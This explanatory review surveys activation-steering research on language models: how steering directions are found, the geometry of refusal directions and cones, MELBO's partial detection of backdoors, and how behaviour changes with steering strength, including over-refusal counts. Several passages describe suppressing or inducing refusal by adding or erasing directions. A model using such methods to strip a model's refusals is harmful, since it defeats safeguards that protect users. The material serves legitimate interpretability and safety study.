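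Divergence can change the text a model produces even when nobody disturbs the model deliberately. Jones repeated runs and changed only how the computer grouped them into batches, which slightly alters rounding. In the smallest model, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

### Attractors and chaos in a finite network

The terms "attractor" and "chaos" describe behaviour over unlimited time. In chaos, for example, nearby states keep separating while staying in a bounded region. Researchers often apply both terms to a single forward pass, but a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so, as Farid points out, only finite-time versions of these ideas apply. Calling refusal an attractor here can mean only that the remaining layers move a set of states towards refusal.

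A positive finite-time exponent does not imply chaos either. For example, the cross-entropy logit with $\alpha = 4$ stretches every difference across the boundary fourfold, but it is a straight line and predictable.

Even the sign of the exponent depends on the units. Multiplying the final activation by 10 adds $\ln(10)/k$ to every exponent, or 0.07 for 32 layers. This addition would vanish over infinitely many layers, but in a real network it could make a negative exponent positive. Comparing exponents between states is reasonable when they are computed for the same model and layers, in the same units.

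Jones's loop applies the same map indefinitely, so terms like "chaotic" have their usual meanings there. It can still take a long time to tell chaos from a slow approach to a repeating pattern. Of 192 runs labelled chaotic in one region, 143 had not settled after 100,000 steps, and the other 49 eventually began to repeat.

Ordinary text generation is a looser case because the context grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Even when a chatbot keeps repeating a sentence, only its recent tokens form a cycle.

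## Finding which directions matter and how many there are

Bisection needs a path to search along, and a gradient or Jacobian describes only the neighbourhood of one state. An activation space with 4,096 dimensions contains far more directions than anyone can test, and random ones rarely change behaviour, so researchers start from a list of candidates. How they build the list limits which boundaries they can find, and partly explains why they disagree about whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

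### Contrasting prompts

The usual candidate is a difference-in-means direction. For matched pairs of prompts, this is the average difference in activations, which is the single vector that best fits the individual differences in the least-squares sense. Often 30 pairs are enough, but the method can only find a behaviour that someone has thought to contrast. The forum post *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* calls such searches "confirmatory", because people find an honesty vector only after deciding to look for one. Averaging also hides variation, and Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that these vectors work on average, but that their effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours.

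A researcher who suspects one vector is not enough can extract several from the same pairs. Singular value decomposition (SVD) returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences they account for. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference. This is an odd choice for steering, because if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the subtraction would leave only zeros and PCA would find nothing.

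### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Training makes this reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping the number of non-zero coefficients small. It needs no labels, but it needs a large sample of activations and a lot of computation, so most researchers rely on published autoencoders. Joad and colleagues found none for one of their three models, so they left it out of that part of their study.

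The objective rewards accurate reconstruction regardless of what later layers do with the activation, so a direction can be prominent and still have little effect. Researchers also have to work out which of the thousands of directions are relevant to a given behaviour. Joad and colleagues ranked them by comparing how often each was active in two contrasting groups of prompts, so this method also relies on a contrast.

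*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) combines the two approaches. It pairs activations from a positive and a negative dataset by nearest neighbour, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences to split one steering vector into several candidate vectors.

### Searching for the largest downstream change

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, did without a contrast altogether. Their method, MELBO, looks for a vector $v$ of fixed length $R$ that, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, it solves

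$$\max_{\|v\| = R}\ \sum_t \big\|h_t^{\text{late}}(v) - h_t^{\text{late}}(0)\big\|^2$$

where the sum runs over token positions. Gradient ascent from different random starting points can settle on different vectors, and the researcher can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. A single prompt is enough data, and nobody has to name a behaviour in advance.

If the length $R$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most of Mack and Turner's examples, an intermediate length gave fluent replies that differed from the usual one. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the usual reply. Short vectors probably have no effect because they don't leave the plateau. The finite length also distinguishes MELBO from the Jacobian, which describes only infinitesimal pushes.

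One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other instances of the same task from 11% to 63%. Subtracting another vector made a larger Qwen model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

MELBO's main weakness is that the large downstream changes it finds aren't always interesting. In a run that produced 32 vectors from one prompt, most only rephrased the model's normal reply, so a person still has to read the outputs. Mack and Turner also report that the method failed to detect subtle backdoors (hidden behaviours trained into a model), although it did find simpler ones. However, they argue that it may find directions that matter on unusual inputs, which an autoencoder can miss if its training data rarely uses them.

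A successor, deep causal transcoding, fits many directions at once. As *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes it, the method approximates the change at the later layer by

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\big(e^{v_\ell \cdot \theta} - 1\big)\,u_\ell$$

Here $\theta$ is the push, each $v_\ell$ is a candidate steering direction, $u_\ell$ is the direction of its effect at the later layer, and $\alpha_\ell$ sets the size of that effect. The exponential makes the response grow faster as the push gets larger, so raising $v_\ell \cdot \theta$ from 1 to 3 multiplies that term by 11. This form worked better in practice than a linear or quadratic one.

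Some changes in behaviour may not correspond to a direction. *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes training 20 sets of small weight changes to push a model towards new behaviours. Only five of the sets corresponded to an interpretable vector.

### A flawed control in GPT-2

Researchers call a direction sensitive when a push along it changes the output more than a comparable push along some control direction, so whether a direction counts as sensitive depends on the control. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a synthetic one with realistic statistics. This seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of its own features.

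In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified a flaw in experiments that push an activation $x$ towards another activation $y$. The push goes along $y - x$, so it removes the original activation as well as adding the new one. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, half of the push's squared length lies along $-x$. They replaced these pushes with differences between two unrelated activations and compared the results over about two million tokens. Pushes that included $-x$ changed the predictions more. Without $-x$, real and synthetic activations gave nearly the same results, so the earlier gap between them was probably due mostly to removing the original activation.

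If interpolating between two activations flips the model's behaviour, the path has crossed a boundary, but the flip may come from losing the first activation rather than from gaining the second. A steering vector built from the second activation may then have little effect.

All the autoencoder directions changed GPT-2's predictions more than uniformly random directions did, but only some had a larger effect than the better control, the differences between unrelated activations. Directions from autoencoders that use fewer directions per activation had stronger effects. The researchers were surprised that end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output, did no better than ordinary ones.

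### Plateau-breaking angles

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead compared a candidate direction with mixtures of it and other candidates. They were testing an implication of the theory that motivated the first plateau studies, that models hold more features than dimensions. If this theory is right, a network should respond to a push along one feature but suppress a push that combines a little of several.

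1. They took the last-token activations of 30 short web texts at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B.
2. They rotated each activation towards a candidate direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They used the median over the 30 texts.
3. They recorded the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half of the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.
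4. They repeated the measurement for mixtures $\cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$ of two perpendicular directions.
5. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta_\varphi \cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\theta_\varphi \sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles at which the two pure directions break the plateau, and $\theta_\varphi$ is the angle at which their mixture does. If both pure directions break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30° when $p = 2$, and at 32° when $p = 2.4$. The mixture's angle approaches 45° as $p$ grows without limit.

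The model behind the equation shows why $p = 2$ privileges no direction. In it, the response depends on $\sum_i w_i |f_i \cdot v|^p$ for feature directions $f_i$ with weights $w_i$. If two perpendicular features each have a weight of 1, a push of length 1 along either gives a sum of 1. An equal mixture has a component of 0.71 along each, which gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ when $p = 2$ but only $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ when $p = 4$. Unequal weights do not make both features give a larger sum than the mixture when $p = 2$. With weights of 4 and 1, the mixture gives 2.5 and the weaker feature gives 1. A sum of squares also cannot single out more features than the space has dimensions, because it has no more independent axes than that.

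The researchers measured $p$ for three kinds of candidate direction and three kinds of control. The random-difference control averages 30 differences between random activations, so it differs from a contrastive direction only in lacking a shared concept.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
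| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the strongest. It held in all six models tested (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and under changes of layer, threshold and measure of response. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered $p$ to about 2. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval for $p$ almost reaches 2.

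Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a toy network whose true features they knew. The network removes noise from its input and has 1,024 neurons to represent 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The true features gave values of $p$ between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values found in the language models. The contrastive directions could therefore be imperfect versions of directions with a higher exponent, but the toy network is too unlike a language model for these results to be strong evidence.

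A direction with a high exponent $p$ is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

A boundary search also can't use the exponent $p$ to find how far away the edge of the plateau is, because the equation divides each direction's push by that direction's own breaking point. The plateau-breaking angles do give that distance, but they measure any downstream change, whether or not behaviour flips. Most of the 33 contrastive directions were for languages, programming languages and concepts such as gender, tense and wealth. The list also includes refusal and honesty, but the paper gives no separate exponent for either and did not test whether the model refused or lied.

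### Many directions can cross one boundary

Later studies found many vectors besides Arditi and colleagues' that can induce refusal. This challenges the single-direction account less than it seems to.

If the boundary is flat, only movement along its normal $w$ matters, and any direction with a positive cosine to $w$ will cross it if the push is long enough. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ with $w$, and each then crosses after a push 2.2 times as long as the margin. The number of perpendicular directions that cross the boundary therefore depends on how long a push the researcher allows.

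The 2024 forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes an extreme case. The author started with a MELBO vector of length 7 that made a small Qwen model reply in code, then searched for perpendicular vectors with the same effect on a later layer. The model has 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 of the vectors produced code. They were much longer than the original, and the ones the author scaled down to length 7 stopped working. A flat boundary has only one normal direction, but 800 perpendicular pushes could all cross it if each were about 28 times as long as the margin, the shortest distance to the boundary.

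But a flat boundary cannot explain the results of averaging the vectors. The average of the first 20 produced no code, and the average of the first two produced it only on some runs. If each vector crossed a flat boundary, their average would cross it too, because it moves the state along the normal by the average of their distances. The region of code-writing states must therefore have a curved or broken boundary, at least at these vectors' distance from the original activation. The author suggests that the model may represent code redundantly or that the long vectors may be adversarial, but is not convinced by either explanation.

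Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits and $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding $v_0$ to a steering vector makes no difference to first order:

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Infinitely many vectors then have the same immediate effect, so steering successfully with a vector doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector. This argument holds only for small pushes, so it doesn't cover pushes large enough to leave a plateau.

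Their experiments add less. They added perpendicular vectors of length one to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found little difference in the replies, but this is a small change if the steering vector is much longer. They also compared contrastive vectors with PCA vectors. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The effects would also be similar if neither vector had much effect at the strengths tested.

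### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. One requirement was that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless instructions. The directions they found induced refusal more effectively than difference-in-means directions.

They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the mixtures of some perpendicular directions $b_i$ with weights that are not negative:

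$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. It excludes negative weights because they could push the model away from refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in the cone became weaker, but more slowly in larger models.

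A flat boundary would also produce such a cone. In the example above, every mixture of the five directions with non-negative weights has a cosine of at least 0.45 with the boundary's normal. The cone therefore shows that many directions can induce refusal, but the model may be responding to only one component that they all share.

Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence for several mechanisms. They first found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Erasing one from the activations also weakened the other in later layers, which showed that the two were not independent. They therefore used a stricter test, which requires that erasing either direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, although each additional one had a weaker effect.

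This is good evidence that one direction does not capture everything, but the number of directions is uncertain. The researchers trained every search on the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions controlling refusal may exist.

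### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues built a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as human. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

Yet steering along them had much the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, all eleven raised the refusal rate from 50%, a baseline the researchers had set, to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which raised the rates to only 65% and 70% in Llama-3-8B and had almost no effect in Qwen-7B, where they were 50% and 47%.

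These results are consistent with the directions sharing a component. If each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with one common direction and the remainders are orthogonal to each other, any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, and pushing the state along any of them moves it 71% as far along the common direction. Joad and colleagues' autoencoder results also support a shared component. They found a small core of features that recurred across categories and a larger set specific to a few. Steering with the average of ten refusal features from any category generally induced refusals, while random features had much weaker effects.

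There are two reasons for caution. Ten of the eleven directions subtract an average from the same pool of benign prompts, which would make them somewhat similar even if the refusals had nothing in common. Most of the reported rates are also so close to 100% that they would hide any differences in strength. At lower strengths, the directions for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests took effect a little more gradually.

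The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. The one for humanising requests made the model stress that it is not a person, and the one for incomplete questions made it say briefly that it was confused. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a similar pattern. On the matched prompts it examined, adding the knowledge direction led the model to explain refusals by what it did not know, while adding the safety direction led it to explain them by harm.

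Erasing directions showed differences that adding them had hidden. When Joad and colleagues erased a safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or humanising. Adding one direction can therefore be enough to cause refusals, even if that direction isn't involved in all of them.

### Counting the dimensions of refusal

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried to count the directions that control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, with no real improvement from adding more. A reply counts as a success only if it is also coherent. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions by SVD, PCA and clustering, and tested them on Qwen2.5-3B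 and Llama-3.1-8B.

One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues that only one direction is needed, but not with the idea that there is a single refusal direction.

Five directions were not enough to suppress refusals in general. Here the researchers contrasted refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. In one test, they asked the model to compare nuclear fission with fusion while instructing it to refuse every request. Suppressing that refusal means making the model disobey an instruction, so the five directions may have fallen short partly because they didn't capture instruction-following. In Qwen, removing three or more directions also began to make replies incoherent, which lowered the score for reasons unrelated to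 refusal. The result rules out only the sets of directions that the researchers extracted, and a better set of five might still work.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts the principal components needed to account for 80% of the variation among activations, and finds that refusals of benign requests need substantially more than refusals of harmful ones. But this count measures how varied the activations are, and many of the components may have no influence on whether the model refuses. Benign requests that a model wrongly refuses may need more components because they cover a wider range of subjects. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, also found that the refuse-or-comply outcome was spread over many directions in Qwen models.

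## How behaviour changes as the push gets stronger

After choosing a direction, a researcher measures how far the model has to move along it before its behaviour changes. A response curve plots how often the behaviour appears at each steering strength, with the layer, token positions and prompts held fixed. The threshold for that direction is the strength at which the curve passes 50%.

### Measuring a response curve

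The researcher picks a range of strengths that includes zero, generates replies to the same prompts at each strength, and scores them. Replies become incoherent when the push is too strong, so the researcher needs to measure fluency alongside the behaviour rate. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), pushing a single neuron made a model's replies colder. Ratings of how distant the replies sounded generally rose up to a strength of 0.4. At 0.5 the ratings stopped rising and coherence dropped, so the stronger push was only making the replies vaguer.

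*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) names three points on the curve of behaviour against push strength: the flip point, the sweet spot and the collapse point. Bas and Novak found that trait expression rises and then falls as the push gets stronger. A push can also cross an unexpected boundary. In the emotion experiments, Qwen2.5 models began to produce Chinese words for the target emotion at strengths of 0.03 and above.

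*VISPA* (2026) measures fluency by reply length, repetition, the share of gibberish, and perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Its replies had a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without. Perplexity is a poor measure by itself because text that repeats one phrase is very easy to predict. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses a judge to score fluency and records the largest tested strength at which the average score stays above a set level. That limit is approximate because the stronger settings tested, such as 4, 10 and 20, are far apart.

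*Genesis Steering* (2026) has one of the more careful designs. At each strength, it reports the behaviour rate over 100 prompts with its standard error, and the shares of degenerate and off-topic replies. It also looks for the lowest strength that cleanly flips the behaviour on each prompt.

### Why a steady push can look like a sudden flip

The log-odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose they start at $b$ and each unit of strength adds $a$. Then

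$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + a\alpha)}}$$

With $b = -4$ and $a = 1$, the probabilities at strengths 0, 3, 4 and 5 are 2%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The first three units of strength add 25 percentage points, and the next two add 46. The log-odds rise by 1 per unit throughout, although on a plot of probability the model seems to flip at around 4.

In general the threshold is at $-b/a$, and the probability climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of $4.4/a$. If $a$ is 10, the whole change takes less than half a unit, and would look like a vertical jump on a coarse set of strengths. Plotting log-odds helps tell a steady change from a real jump, because a steady change gives a straight line, whereas a real jump gives a line that is flat and then steep. Sampled replies reveal little in the tails, since with 50 replies the lowest rate above zero is 2%, or log-odds of −3.9. First-token logits can measure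 much more extreme log-odds.

Averaging over prompts hides how abrupt the change is for each one. Suppose half the prompts have a threshold of 2 and half have a threshold of 6, all with $a = 1$. The average curve passes 50% at strength 4, but its slope there is only 0.10 per unit because every prompt is 2 units from its own threshold. A single prompt's slope at its threshold is 0.25. Braun suggests that variation in the strength each prompt needs may be one reason steering vectors are unreliable, so it is worth recording the threshold for each prompt.

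### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the S-shaped curve for a much simplified language model. They assume that:

- every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept;
- a token's probability depends only on whether it shares the context's concept, and is higher if it does;
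- the model assigns each context a vector, with no restriction on what it can be, and one matrix turns that vector into logits;
- training has reproduced the true next-token probabilities exactly.

The steering vector is a difference in means. Adding it with strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of token $z$ from $p(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

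Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and negative or zero for all others.

Take a vocabulary of four words. After a flat context, "fine" and "okay" have probabilities of 45% each, "happy" has 9% and "ecstatic" has 1%. After a joyful context the figures are 5%, 5%, 60% and 30%. Steering the flat context towards joy gives:

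| Strength | "fine" or "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 40% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 31% | 69% | 99.9% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% | over 99.9% |

The total probability of the joyful words follows an S-curve, as the theory implies for any target concept. Most individual tokens, including "happy", rise in probability to a peak and then decline, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. When the push is strong enough, "ecstatic" displaces all other words, so the concept's total probability is high but the text is one word repeated.

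Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the rise in cross-entropy is approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \operatorname{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how common context $j$ is and $\operatorname{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that may follow it. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small push therefore quadruples its cost, while the log-odds of the target concept only about double their movement. This favours the smallest push that does the job.

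Real transformers also rescale their activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rescaling makes the logits approach a limit as the steering strength grows, and that the limit depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. At that limit, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked.

Tests of the predictions covered eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters and 12 concepts, including joy, optimism and mathematics. The peaks in token probabilities and the U-shaped loss curve appeared consistently, at least with steering at middle or late layers. The S-curve appeared in most cases and was cleaner for joy than for lying. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In one such case, the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise.

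Under its usual instructions, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A score based on joyful words can therefore stay at its maximum long after the replies become unusable. This probably explains part of the difference from the inverted U that Bas and Novak found.

### Steering and context in one equation

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put both kinds of influence into one model based on Bayes' rule. The rule states that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In their account the hypothesis is that the model should answer as a certain persona, steering changes the prior odds,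 and examples supply the evidence:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $b$ is the starting log-odds, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. Earlier work found that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, so the researchers model the evidence as growing with $N^{1-\beta}$ rather than $N$. The steering term is the same for every prompt, so they treat it as part of the prior. This assumes that the model represents the persona along a single direction.

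The threshold is where the log-odds are zero. Solving for $N$ gives the number of examples needed at each strength:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

Suppose $b = -4$, $a = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50%. At steering strengths of 1, 2 and 3, it needs 9, 4 and 1. A push that changes no answers by itself can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed to flip the model's behaviour.

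Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five persona datasets. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover the less worrying personas "Subscribes to Moral Nihilism" and "Believes Life Has No Meaning". Each dataset contains 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. At each of 33 steering strengths, the researchers put up to 128 questions in the prompt, all answered as the persona would, and read the probability of the next answer from the logits.

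For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities at strengths not used to fit it. The predicted number of examples at the threshold had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured number. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, although Qwen's threshold correlation was lower, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for the probabilities and needed far fewer examples.

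These results are strong, but a high correlation is easier to get here than it sounds. Most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and any smooth surface that rises from near 0 to near 1 in roughly the right place would correlate well. The researchers also fitted averages over 100 randomly drawn prompts, so the equation does not predict when a particular conversation will flip. The equation is a logistic regression with two added terms, so it would fit just as well if steering and examples added in log-odds for a reason unrelated to beliefs.

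The equation holds only for pushes from about −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas and from −3 to 3 for the others. With much stronger pushes, the probability of a matching answer went to 50% even after a long run of examples. A probability of 50% normally marks the boundary, but here the model had stopped responding sensibly to the question and was answering at chance. A search for the 50% point has to rule out this kind of collapse. A fluency check won't detect it in a one-word answer, but testing slightly weaker and stronger pushes will, because the probability should pass through 50% at a real boundary and stay there after a collapse.

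### Curves with other shapes

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found three shapes of curve in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. The model worked through 50 tasks with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Yap built vectors for five traits, including autonomy and eagerness to use tools. In the table, actions are tool calls other than questions to the user.

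| Strength | Autonomy: actions per task | Autonomy: tasks with no tool call | Tool use: actions per task | Tool use: tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The autonomy vector's effect follows an inverted U as its strength increases, and ends in collapse. Yap describes the tool-use curve as a phase transition because the model used no tools in more of the tasks at moderate strengths, then switched at higher strengths to a new pattern in which 88% of its calls were web searches. The persistence and risk-taking vectors only suppressed behaviour, so the model asked fewer questions but did little else instead.

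"Phase transition" is a strong term for a pattern tested at only three non-zero strengths. The average number of actions rises with each increase in strength, but the share of tasks with no tool call rises from 38% to 58% and then falls to 26%. With 50 tasks per condition, that rise is only about two standard errors, while the fall is better supported. Yap's standardised effect size for actions also fell from 0.63 to 0.39 between strengths 2 and 3, even though the average more than doubled. The actions must therefore have been spread very unevenly across tasks, and a few tasks probably account for many of the searches.

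The suppression curves show a problem with one-sided scores. Yap's autonomy score for a task is 1 if the model never asks the user anything. At strength 5 the model made no tool calls, so it received a perfect autonomy score.

The curve also depends on the timing of the push. At strength 2, steering towards autonomy had an effect size of 1.01 on actions when Yap added the vector at every position, 0.61 with the vector added only while the model read the prompt, and 0.02 with it added only while the model wrote. Yap concludes that this model's processing of the prompt determines whether it asks or acts, possibly because many of its layers carry a running summary of the text forward. Other architectures may behave differently.

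### Thresholds that move between chat and agent tasks

Researchers usually calibrate steering on single chat messages, but many models now work as agents that plan, call tools and read the results. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured full response curves in both settings, using the same instructions and vector. Each threshold in the table is the midpoint of a fitted S-curve for steering towards refusal.

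| Model | Chat threshold | Agent threshold | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

A strength of 25 is too weak to reach the midpoint for Qwen2.5-7B in chat, but is well past it in the agent setting. How the two settings compare therefore depends on the strength chosen. Steering had ten times as large an effect in the agent setting as in chat at one strength, and 0.84 times as large an effect at another, because the agent curve rises earlier and both curves eventually level off.

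Differences in activation length can't explain why Llama's threshold rose in the agent setting. Pinto found that activations there were 86% to 91% as long as in chat, so the same vector is a larger push relative to them, which should lower the agent threshold in every model. Differences in how far the activations already pointed along the steering direction did not account for the shifts either.

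The evidence that thresholds can rise is weaker than the evidence that they can fall. It comes only from Llama, and under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths, the confidence interval for Llama's shift includes zero. Unlike the agent prompt, the chat prompt contained an instruction that encouraged compliance. That might have made refusals harder to induce in chat, which could explain some of the fall in thresholds for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma.

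Pinto excluded one result that would have been the largest rise in threshold among the 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2-7B's fitted threshold went from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent setting. But the agent's response had reached 0.995 at strength 30 and dropped to about zero at strength 43, where only 1% of the output was coherent. The fitting program had drawn a falling curve, and 37.1 was the midpoint of that drop. The measured response first crossed 0.5 at a strength 3.6 lower in the agent setting than in chat.

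### Solving for a chosen behaviour

Reading a response curve backwards gives the strength that produces a chosen rate. If the log-odds are a straight line, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{a}\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - b\right)$$

With $b = -4$ and $a = 1$, a refusal rate of 90% needs a strength of 6.2. In real models, the log-odds of refusal don't rise in a straight line with strength, so researchers search for the right strength instead of calculating it from the formula.

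Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered Llama-3.3-70B's attitude to risk. They offered the model a choice between 50 tokens (a currency here) for certain and a 50% chance of winning $n$ tokens. They controlled the switching point, the value of $n$ at which the model takes the gamble half the time. A chooser who cared only about the average payout would switch at 100. In the main test, the unsteered model switched at around 125.

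To find a steering direction, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations at layer 48 whether the model would gamble. They then solved for the strength in steps:

1. Choose a target switching point, such as 60.
2. Try a coarse grid of strengths. At each one, vary $n$, record how often the model gambles, and interpolate to find the switching point.
3. Pick two strengths whose switching points lie on either side of the target.
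4. Bisect between them, as in a search for a boundary, until the switching point is within a set tolerance of the target.

The search could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. When the switching point is 30, the model is equally likely to choose a guaranteed 50 tokens or a gamble worth 15 on average. Prompting gave much less control. Telling the model that it was "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect, while "slightly" made it gamble even at 20 to 25 tokens.

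The search stops only when the measured switching point is close to the target, so the small error mostly shows that the search worked. The same strength might give a different switching point in a differently worded lottery, and Pinto's results are a reason to check.

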